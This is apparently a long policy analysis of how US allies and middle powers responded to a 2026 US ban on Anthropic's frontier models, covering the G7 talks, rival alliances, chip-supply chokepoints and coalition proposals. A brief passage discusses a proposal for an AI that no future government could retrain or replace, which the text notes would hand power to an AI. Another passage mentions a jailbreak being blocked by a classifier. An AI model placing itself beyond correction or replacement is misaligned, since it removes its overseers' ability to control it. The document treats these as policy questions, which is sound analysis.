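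Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She said that European use of the best models would benefit both sides, and she praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Only Macron pointed to a harm to the United States, and he was predicting lost business, not making a threat. None of the four is reported to have made European regulation, public contracts or sites for data centres conditional on restored access.

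The main proposal was to let "trusted partners" use the restricted models. Several delegations discussed wider access with American officials at the opening dinner on 15 June, mainly with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Three diplomats described the talks to Reuters, and one said the partners could be countries or companies. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies. Macron led the discussion on the final day, but he had also discussed options with Amodei and planned separate meetings with Meta and OpenAI executives, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

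The scheme would have limited American power very little even if Washington had agreed to it. Clubic points out that the United States would still have decided who counted as trusted and could have withdrawn the status on its own. The five governments in our example want a contract that sets the conditions for ending access, while the delegations at Evian were asking for a place on a list. A selective list also encourages each government to show that it deserves a place more than its neighbours do. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicted that talk of such a scheme would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

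Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led coalition to set international rules for AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum for testing models. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the coalition but that the lunch produced no binding commitments. Canada's support is consistent with Carney's warning three days earlier, because a country can try to depend less on American companies and still want a say in the rules while it depends on them.

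In their joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the technology might affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. They reached no agreement on access. The G7 was a poor place to make demands of the United States, because it works by consensus and the United States is a member. The other six would have needed to meet separately, agree on what to withhold and then present their terms, and they had less than a week between the order and the end of the summit.

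### What ended the ban?

Domestic bargaining explains the end of the ban better than allied pressure does. On the day of the order, before any ally had responded, an American official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened the defences of its national security agencies, perhaps within a few weeks. The ban lasted eighteen days, which fits that estimate, so allied complaints are not needed to explain its timing.

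The terms also suggest a deal between the American government and the company, and none of them concerned access for allied governments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and give the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Lutnick's conditions were similar, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had to search for security risks and fix them, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models.

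Americans also got Mythos 5 back first. On 25 June The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the EU was negotiating with the White House over access. The next day, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to dozens of companies and partners that the government trusted, according to a letter described in Mint's *Trump administration rolls back part of Anthropic model ban*. According to Anthropic, these were American organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

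Allied pressure may have made officials more willing to restore Fable abroad as well as at home. They also had a practical reason to do so, since Anthropic could not have reopened a public service to Americans alone without a way to check nationality. American customers had lost the model too, and security experts objected strongly. An open letter against the order had more than 80 signatures according to The Next Web and more than 170 according to DW. The signatories had an interest in playing down the danger, but the complaint came from American firms, and American officials had to listen to it. The Next Web calls the politics behind the reversal hazy, partly because nobody has established how much competition with foreign rivals mattered.

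### Trusted partners after June

After the summit, "trusted partner" came to describe companies chosen by Washington more than allied states. In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organizations could use the newest frontier models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official disputed this, saying the administration did not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). By September a "trusted partner" programme gave companies access to the most advanced models before the public, but outsiders did not know its rules, as The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported. The G7 idea appears to have produced no agreement between governments by December 2026.

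Allied governments went on negotiating separately, although the EU negotiated for its members as a group. At the start of July, an EU delegation was in Washington to arrange a regular technology dialogue on frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in Ya Libnan that the EU's own legislation was "not up for negotiation". He also said the EU wanted Anthropic's Mythos and could meanwhile use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, so it was not completely dependent on one company. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

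Britain risked losing access to new American models for safety checks. Its AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release, and had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The news came as Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer, was presenting Britain to the United Nations as an "honest broker" between countries on AI.

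The White House reversed the decision in October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's account that the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. If that account is right, his lobbying succeeded in about three weeks, whereas Britain's request in June had failed. But in June Britain apparently wanted an exemption from a ban on all foreigners, while in the autumn it wanted to resume work that could also help the United States find faults in American models. Britain regained access, but no guarantee against another suspension has been reported.

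### Pax Silica

Two standing groups also sought members in 2026, one led by the United States and the other by China. The American group, Pax Silica, aims to secure AI supply chains, from critical minerals and semiconductors to data centres and models. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. France at first opposed EU participation, but the EU joined in late June, while Europeans were still waiting for Mythos. Brookings concludes that middle powers default to a framework convened by Washington when they have not built their own.

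Members can expect technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in the supply chain, but membership does not guarantee access to frontier models. Washington can also offer or withhold other benefits. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). In November the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to data centres run by third parties in countries under arms embargoes. The same rule required licences for sales to five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

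Pax Silica can make its members less dependent on Chinese minerals and factories, but it gives them little help in bargaining with the United States, because the United States organises it. If its members wanted to limit American power to cut off their access to an AI model, they would have to coordinate outside the meetings that Washington convenes.

Some members of Pax Silica recognise its limits. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could and build around the parts they could not use. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it gains if governments think this way, but his description fits what the EU did. In the month it joined Pax Silica, the EU was also promoting plans for "gigafactories", large computing centres meant to give Europe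 processing power that it controls.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's counterpart, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, has 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to an October survey of both groups in Business Standard. Indonesia has also joined, and Singapore has said it is considering membership. Members hope to gain a voice in regional and global AI standards. Beijing presents the organisation as open to all, and many Chinese companies publish open-weight models. China has separately given grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, an American research group that tracks development finance.

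Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes the difference in tone between the two groups to the allies each organiser already has. The United States has a large network of allies and can be selective, while China has to court countries outside that network. Countries that both sides want to attract, which Chan calls "swing countries", therefore have some bargaining power.

Kazakhstan has joined both groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, then to Shanghai three weeks later to sign as a founding member of the Chinese organisation. The country has minerals needed for AI hardware and cheap electricity for data centres. It has agreed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley", and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. By hedging, Kazakhstan gets investment from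 both sides, along with chips from the American side and a say in standards from the Chinese side.

Washington wants to make it harder for countries to work with both sides. The State Department said that no member of Pax Silica could count as trusted if it was also "substantively engaging" in projects built on a rival vision of "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The warning clearly applies to Kazakhstan, and it could discourage Singapore from joining the Chinese organisation. The wording lets Washington decide how much involvement is too much, so it could tolerate a member that attends meetings in Shanghai but object to one that adopts Chinese standards.

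If the United States enforced the warning, countries that now benefit from both groups would have to weigh one group's benefits against the other's. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, describes her country's position as precarious for this reason. Some hedging would survive because it does not require formal membership. The Saudi company Humain, for example, launched a platform in September that runs on an open Chinese model, while the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, says that even Japan, a close American ally, will not reject cheaper Chinese models for low-risk uses.

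### What followed Carney's appeal at Davos?

Carney had argued for a third course at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. He said that countries that negotiate alone with a dominant power negotiate from weakness and compete with one another to be the most accommodating. The same danger arises in the model of a leader that approaches followers one by one. In a passage quoted by William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, Carney called for "coalitions that work" on particular issues, with partners who share enough common ground, rather than a single permanent bloc. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and the giant companies that run most of the world's cloud computing.

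Canada's clearest joint commitment is on defence. It became the first country outside the EU to join Security Action for Europe (SAFE), the EU's €150 billion defence procurement programme, which lets Canadian firms bid for contracts. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites this membership as one of Canada's advantages and argues that Canada and Britain should now work together on AI. SAFE shows that middle powers can sign a funded agreement, but it does not create a common position on access to AI models or stop Canada or an EU member from accepting a separate American offer.

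Countries have committed to less in their agreements on AI itself. Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent in February to cooperate on AI, which is useful for research and investment but does not commit them to negotiating together. Much of what Carney described at Davos also consisted of deals between Canada and individual partners, including a dozen trade and security agreements signed in six months and new partnerships with China and Qatar. Such deals make Canada less dependent on the United States, but they do not commit Canada and its partners to refuse separate American offers.

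Most other joint efforts were still proposals. At the United Nations, Burnham called for a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, and he plans to make this the main issue of Britain's G20 presidency. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". The United States also belongs to the G20, so Britain will face the same difficulty there that the six faced at Evian.

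### Joint, bilateral or hedged?

The table sorts the main responses by what governments did rather than what they said they wanted. It lists the EU as a joint actor because the Commission negotiates for 27 countries, although institutions in France, Germany and Italy had separate access to Mythos before June.

| Response | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G7 talks on trusted partners | Joint request | No agreement on access |
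| EU talks on Mythos | Joint among EU members | Tests of Mythos 5 by September, but not of Mythos 5.1 |
| Britain's reported request in June | Bilateral | Reported refusal |
| Britain's lobbying over its testing institute | Bilateral | Access restored in October |
| Pax Silica membership | Joint in form, accommodation in substance | Supply-chain cooperation without guaranteed access to models |
| Kazakhstan's membership of both groups | Hedged | Investment from both sides and an American warning |
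| Saudi use of Nvidia chips and a Chinese model | Hedged | Technology from both sides |
| Canada's entry into SAFE | Joint | Defence contracts, but no AI terms |

When America's closest allies wanted access to frontier models, most accommodated the United States individually. The EU was the main exception. Its members already had common institutions before the crisis, so they did not have to build a coalition in a few days. Hedging was more common among countries that both powers were courting, such as Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The public record shows no case of full collective bargaining.

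Membership counts can make joint action look more widespread than it was. Pax Silica has 24 signatories and its Chinese rival has 29 founders, but a country that joins a group led by one of the two strongest AI powers is mostly choosing which supplier to work with, or, like Kazakhstan, choosing both. The counts would also miss governments that coordinated their requests to Washington in private, as they had good reason to do.

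Washington encouraged other governments to respond separately by dealing with them one at a time. Chatham House says the administration prefers bilateral partnerships, often involving AI companies, and cites OpenAI's data-centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. Many governments also had too much to lose from a quarrel with Washington. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Business Standard that alignment with the United States may be vital for Britain and Germany because they need American chips and data centres.

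The ban was too short and too general to test how well a coalition could hold. Washington gave its allies a common complaint by cutting everyone off, then removed much of that complaint when Fable returned on 1 July. A government organising a joint refusal during those weeks would have seen its partners regain access before they had agreed on terms. The later restrictions affected particular institutions at different times, so the EU in September and Britain in October had less reason to wait for each other.

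Some governments also built up their own AI capacity. France continued to rely on Mistral, whose newest model outperforms some advanced Chinese ones, and Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers. Neither effort had produced a substitute for Mythos by the autumn, but both may still strengthen the two countries in later negotiations.

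## What leverage do the states behind the leader hold?

Several of America's allies have jurisdiction over firms that American AI companies depend on, though the allies made no public threats when they lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Factories in Taiwan make most of the processors that train American models, using Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Korean memory. The bargaining power this gives a follower depends on how quickly the United States could find another supplier and how much the follower would lose by stopping sales.

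### Machines, factories and memory

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines (IBTimes Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019, so a newcomer would probably need a decade or more to develop comparable machines. The United States would start with an advantage because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the machines' light sources.

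In the third quarter of 2026, 13 percent of ASML's equipment sales went to the United States, 32 percent to Taiwan, 31 percent to South Korea and 23 percent to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). A Dutch ban on sales to the United States alone would therefore put about €1.1 billion in quarterly sales at risk. ASML could probably sell many of those machines elsewhere, since it expects demand to exceed supply through 2028.

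A Dutch ban on supplying chipmaking machines to the United States would hardly affect American AI, because most American AI chips come from Taiwan. To slow production of those chips, the Dutch would have to stop supplying Taiwan as well, which would put about €3.8 billion a quarter at risk and hurt Taiwan first. Even then, Taiwanese factories could keep running the machines they already have. Refusing them spare parts and engineers would reduce output sooner than refusing new machines, but ASML would lose some of the €3.3 billion a quarter it earns from servicing and upgrades.

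Taiwan's TSMC held a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent, as The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports. These figures include older kinds of chip, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced ones. TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory in 2020 to volume production there, and a company without its experience would take longer.

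Taiwan could do more damage to American AI than any other follower, but it is the least able to bear the consequences. North American customers provided about 70 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024. At that share, cutting them off would have cost TSMC about $28 billion of its $40.2 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Taiwan also relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

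High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts the rounded shares of second-quarter HBM revenue at 50 percent for SK hynix and 33 percent for Samsung, both Korean, and 18 percent for the American firm Micron. Micron could not replace the Korean supply quickly. The main new memory factories will start production only in 2028, according to a market researcher quoted in ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026).

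South Korea could therefore do serious damage within months, but it also has a lot to lose. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the class of memory that includes HBM, approached $200 billion in the third quarter. According to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), Samsung and SK hynix together had 67 percent of it, or about $130 billion. If they cut off American buyers, they could sell some of that memory to other customers, who are also short of it. But South Korea also depends on American troops to deter North Korea.

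### Materials, energy, capital and customers

By common estimates, Japanese companies make about 90 percent of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and about half of its silicon wafers. Chipmakers can take a year or more to test and approve a substitute. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a third material to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept their factories running and found other suppliers, some of them Korean. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost much of their Korean business. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

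China did better with rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and chip-making equipment. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply, and new refineries elsewhere take years to build. In October 2025 Beijing announced licensing rules that would have covered even foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later, it agreed to suspend them for a year in a deal in which Washington cut tariffs and paused a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Rare earths and the magnets made from them earn China only a few billion dollars a year, while the industries that need them are worth far more. China also doesn't depend on the United States for its defence, and no other follower has both advantages.

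Energy is a much weaker chokepoint, since the United States buys less than 1 percent of its electricity from Canada and can build data centres in many places. In March 2025 the province of Ontario put a 25 percent surcharge on power it sold to three American states, but suspended it a day later after President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium. Cheap power also has limited value. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that doubling electricity prices would cost an American data centre less than a one-year delay would. A follower with power ready to connect can therefore offer companies speed, but a company it turned away could build elsewhere.

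Capital is also easy to replace as long as investors are eager to buy into AI. Gulf state funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026). Brookings reports that five American companies may spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. The Gulf money equals about 3 percent of that amount.

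Customers outside the United States matter more. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of its consumer use came from abroad, though the foreign share of its revenue may be lower. The European Union produces about a sixth of the world's output, so developers would struggle to replace it as a market. Brookings points out that access to that market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. But a boycott would hurt European banks and hospitals immediately, while it would hurt the developer only as its revenue fell.

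### Why holding a chokepoint is not enough

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term *weaponized interdependence* in a 2019 article in *International Security*. Trade, finance and communications tend to run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs both legal power over the companies that run the hub and government bodies able to use that power. If a company serves an AI model from its own computers, its home state might be able to monitor foreign customers' use of the model and cut off their access.

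Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. SWIFT is a Belgian company under EU law. In 2012, after heavy American pressure, the EU ordered it to disconnect Iranian banks. In November 2018 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again, despite the EU's jurisdiction and against its wishes, because American sanctions threatened the network and the banks on its board.

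The Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence, but ASML's machines also need American light sources and German optics. The United States can therefore restrict exports of some machines under its own law, and Germany could stop production by withholding the optics. A Dutch threat against the United States would invite American restrictions on the parts ASML needs to fill its other orders.

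A follower also weakens its chokepoint by using it, as Japan did in 2019, because customers then pay for substitutes they had thought too expensive. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid, and that mutual dependence should be a reason for restraint on all sides. This is good advice about public threats, but dependence restrains Washington only if it believes that supplies might stop, so governments need a credible plan for stopping them even if they never mention it.

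### The Dutch and Japanese decisions of 2023

The Netherlands and Japan used their chokepoints against China in 2023, at the request of the United States. In October 2022 the United States had forbidden its own firms to supply Chinese factories that made advanced chips. As under CoCom, the ban would achieve little if allied firms such as Tokyo Electron or ASML filled the orders. Washington needed both countries to take part because Japan's Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion lithography, the most advanced kind below EUV.

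President Biden met the Japanese prime minister on 13 January 2023 and the Dutch prime minister four days later. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington at the end of the month but did not publish it. Japan required export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment from July, and the Netherlands required them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines from September. Under American pressure, the Netherlands had already kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Neither country named China in its rules, but China responded in July by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

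The Dutch and Japanese governments kept the right to write and administer their own controls, but that right proved limited. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to some older ASML machines that the Dutch had chosen not to restrict, and in September 2024 the Netherlands brought those machines under Dutch licences. In December 2024 the United States tightened its rules on foreign-made equipment but exempted both countries because it considered their controls adequate. A month later it included them among eighteen partners that could import American AI chips without a national cap. The next administration scrapped that scheme in May 2025, before it took effect.

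No public evidence shows that The Hague and Tokyo jointly demanded anything in return. They negotiated over how much of their own trade to give up, and the benefits they received were exemptions from American restrictions that Washington could later change. Guaranteed access to American AI was not an obvious request in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, but it would be more obvious now.

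This is weaker evidence against separate negotiation than it may seem. The Dutch and Japanese governments had their own concerns about Chinese military technology, so they may have wanted some of the controls anyway. If they had refused, Washington could also have applied its own law to many of the machines because they contained American parts, as it did later in 2023. A joint position would have made that more awkward for Washington, but would not have removed the legal basis for it.

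The Netherlands can still refuse US demands for tighter export controls. In November 2026 it formally rejected the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would give allies 150 days to tighten their controls further, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch government cited national sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, or roughly €9 billion, to come from China.

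### How much do followers need the best models?

A follower needs a chokepoint less if it can make do with open-weight models. In July 2025, Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* estimated that leading open models such as DeepSeek's were about half a year behind the frontier. That estimate is old for this field, but in September 2026 Brookings still described Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain.

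How much a country loses by using a model six months behind the best depends on how fast models improve. If the best model becomes 10 percent more valuable every six months, the country gets about 91 percent of the best model's value. If the value doubles in that time, it gets half. The loss also varies by use. An older model may translate documents well enough, but a power company using it to look for flaws in its software may miss those that an attacker with a newer model can find. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, doubts that every task will need the best AI, but thinks the odds of needing it for some are high enough that a responsible middle power shouldn't give up access.

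The lag could also grow. Developers of cheaper models often use *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If Washington kept the strongest models for its own agencies and a few trusted buyers, others could no longer distill them.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors at Carnegie build four scenarios from the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. A few American companies have systems that nobody can copy, and Washington has the means and the motive to restrict access to them. Some middle powers would do best to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. The other scenarios' names suggest how the advice changes: "Tiered Access" for a large premium and slow progress, "Transform or Die" for a small premium and fast progress, and "Adopt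 for Advantage" for a small premium and slow progress.

They think chokepoints are worth having, and worth building up in advance, in almost every scenario, and most of all in those that are worst for middle powers. By the time a government knows it lives in Chokepoint World, it will be too late to start a company like ASML.

### Trading for access

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four paths: specialise, align, share or hedge. A country that specialises tries to make itself indispensable in one or two parts of the supply chain, then uses that position to bargain for access. It also has to keep control of what it builds. Chatham House now counts Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss, though many people in Britain took it as a vote of confidence. Chatham House wants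 governments to have the power to block such sales.

A country that aligns commits itself to one superpower's technology. The United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access. It advises governments to put the conditions for suspending access in writing and to keep enough technical staff to be able to leave the arrangement. A country that hedges buys from several suppliers and insists on systems that work with all of them. Hedging requires skilled staff and may make every supplier suspicious, so it suits rich countries that face no immediate existential threat, such as Singapore and Japan.

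Forethought proposes the most ambitious bargain. Middle powers would demand the same commercial terms that American firms get and comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they would host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. To deter a refusal, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside mainstream opinion.

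These states' threat to turn to China is hard to believe. Taiwan needs protection from China itself, and Japan and South Korea would give up their alliances with the United States for access to AI software. Britain and Canada sell no equipment that Beijing would want as much. The threat might become believable if Washington withdrew both AI access and military protection, since these countries would then have less to lose.

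As a fallback, Forethought proposes that the United States design its most powerful AI to refuse any order to attack or subjugate other countries. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. But for the commitment to be binding, no future American government could retrain or replace the system, which would mean permanently handing power to an AI. Outsiders would also find the commitment very hard to verify.

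Anton Leicht prefers ordinary access deals too. He wants middle powers to adopt AI well, attract American investment and make American companies depend on them. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* adds that these countries should keep bottlenecks such as robotics factories instead of selling them for quick money. He admits that such deals leave a country's fate partly dependent on American decisions.

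### Building together

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) wants the EU to start a "capability club" with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The members would jointly research alternatives to today's methods, give one another access to their large computing centres and share the results with poorer countries. ECFR would leave regulation for later because most middle powers care more about innovation. The club would cost little at first and give every member something to use. But a new method might not work, and if it did, an American company with more chips could probably exploit it faster.

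Brookings proposes that countries pool whatever requires scale, such as large training runs, and leave applications to each country. It thinks the best opportunity is in robotics and industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where governments care who controls a system and may exclude Chinese suppliers however low their prices. Governments would promise to buy products from one another's companies, giving those companies the revenue to grow. The proposal would not end dependence on American chips. For example, Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

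*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could together build competitive frontier models. It reports that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, but says the computing capacity that mid-sized economies already have, plan or could soon build would probably be enough.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, gives the most detailed budget for such a project. His individual figures add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

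| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to reduce political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented and public computing power until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with research | $3 billion |

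The project would cost about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies may spend in 2026. Leicht considers this comparison misleading, because those companies need computing power to serve billions of users, while the project would mostly do research. He instead compares the project with the computing power that one major American developer has already scheduled. This comparison is better, but American developers will probably add more computing power while the project is catching up. He also expects the total cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

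Leicht thinks the likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. The project's $125 billion a year would be about 0.5 percent of their combined output. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American output at its peak and the Apollo programme about 0.8 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. So the founders could afford the project, but they have committed far less. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors. At Leicht's prices, €30 billion would buy about 370,000 chips with their data centres, an eighth of what he thinks the project needs. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that capacity within reach would suffice, unless training becomes much cheaper.

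The project would also need American chips, which Washington could refuse to export. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. The coalition would demand only that Washington keep allowing chip sales, and Nvidia would have reason to lobby on its side. But a coalition that used its chokepoints to protect the project could no longer trade them for access to American models. Leicht does not expect governments to spend the money. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj objects that an essay that sets such a high standard risks becoming a case for doing nothing.

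Leicht sees little use in a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that second-best models won't help if Washington restricts the best ones, and that followers should simply import the best ones if it doesn't. But neither case covers the eighteen-day cut-off in June, when a hospital or bank that lost access would have wanted a slightly worse model that nobody could switch off. Existing open-weight models could meet much of that need, so a government may get more from servers, staff and tested fallback plans than from paying to train another model.

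### When does pooling beat a separate deal?

Follower states gain most from acting together when the developer could replace what one of them offers with what another offers. If Norway refuses a data centre, the developer can build in Canada, and if one fund refuses to invest, another will. A developer can also manage without one medium-sized market more easily than without several. A government therefore gets little by refusing alone, but these governments could get much more if they all refused until each was offered the same terms.

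AI chips require EUV machines, advanced chips and Korean memory, and none of these can replace another. South Korea could therefore disrupt production without help from the Netherlands, and a Dutch cut-off on top of a Korean one would add little damage. A country in this position needs its partners to protect it from retaliation and bear some of its losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that guaranteed access is worth 20 to South Korea. Withholding memory chips would cost it 10 in lost sales and 30 in American retaliation, so it would end up 20 worse off even if it won the guarantee. If four other countries would each gain 20 from the same guarantee and each paid South Korea 7, it would end up 8 better off and they would each gain 13. The example works only if money can make up for retaliation, which is doubtful if Washington threatens to withdraw its troops. The guarantee must also cover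 all five countries. If South Korea could get the 20 for itself just by hinting at a cut-off, it would have no reason to wait for partners.

A separate deal is better for a country that has something the leader wants soon and cannot easily get from another country, especially when the frontier premium is large and a coalition would take years to form. The Emirates' agreement fits this description. Pooling is more attractive when progress is slow enough for a joint project to be worthwhile, or when the members already have common institutions. Chatham House thinks that sharing works best among states that face common threats, trust one another and can enforce collective discipline, and that small groups may coordinate more easily than the whole EU.

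Since December 2023, the EU's anti-coercion law has allowed it to answer economic pressure on one member with joint measures, including export restrictions, which a weighted majority of governments can approve. The Dutch export controls of 2023 were a national decision. If the EU treated a cut-off of AI models as coercion, it could share responsibility for withholding ASML's machines among 27 countries, making the Netherlands harder to single out.

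Washington could also apply its warning about rival groups to a club of middle powers. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that rules out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and doesn't mention China. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter.

A coalition would also have to attract the states with the most to withhold. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have some of the strongest positions in the chip supply chain, but they rely on American protection and can offer Washington something valuable on their own. Canada, which has argued most openly for joint action, has much less to withhold. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join a project to build frontier AI, though he thinks another cut-off or two could change that.

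## Can governments restrain a leading company rather than its home state?

A company looks easier to restrain than the United States because it needs foreign customers, has to obey the law wherever it sells, and cannot impose tariffs. But restraining one company reduces its country's lead only if no other company there can quickly replace it.

### How long does an AI company stay ahead?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of how capable AI models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after GPT-4, up to June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days.

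The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but often one OpenAI model replaced another. Scores in Epoch's table put OpenAI ahead from August 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. A company can therefore stay ahead for much longer than seven weeks. The table gives no score for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, so the index may miss a lead that a company keeps to itself.

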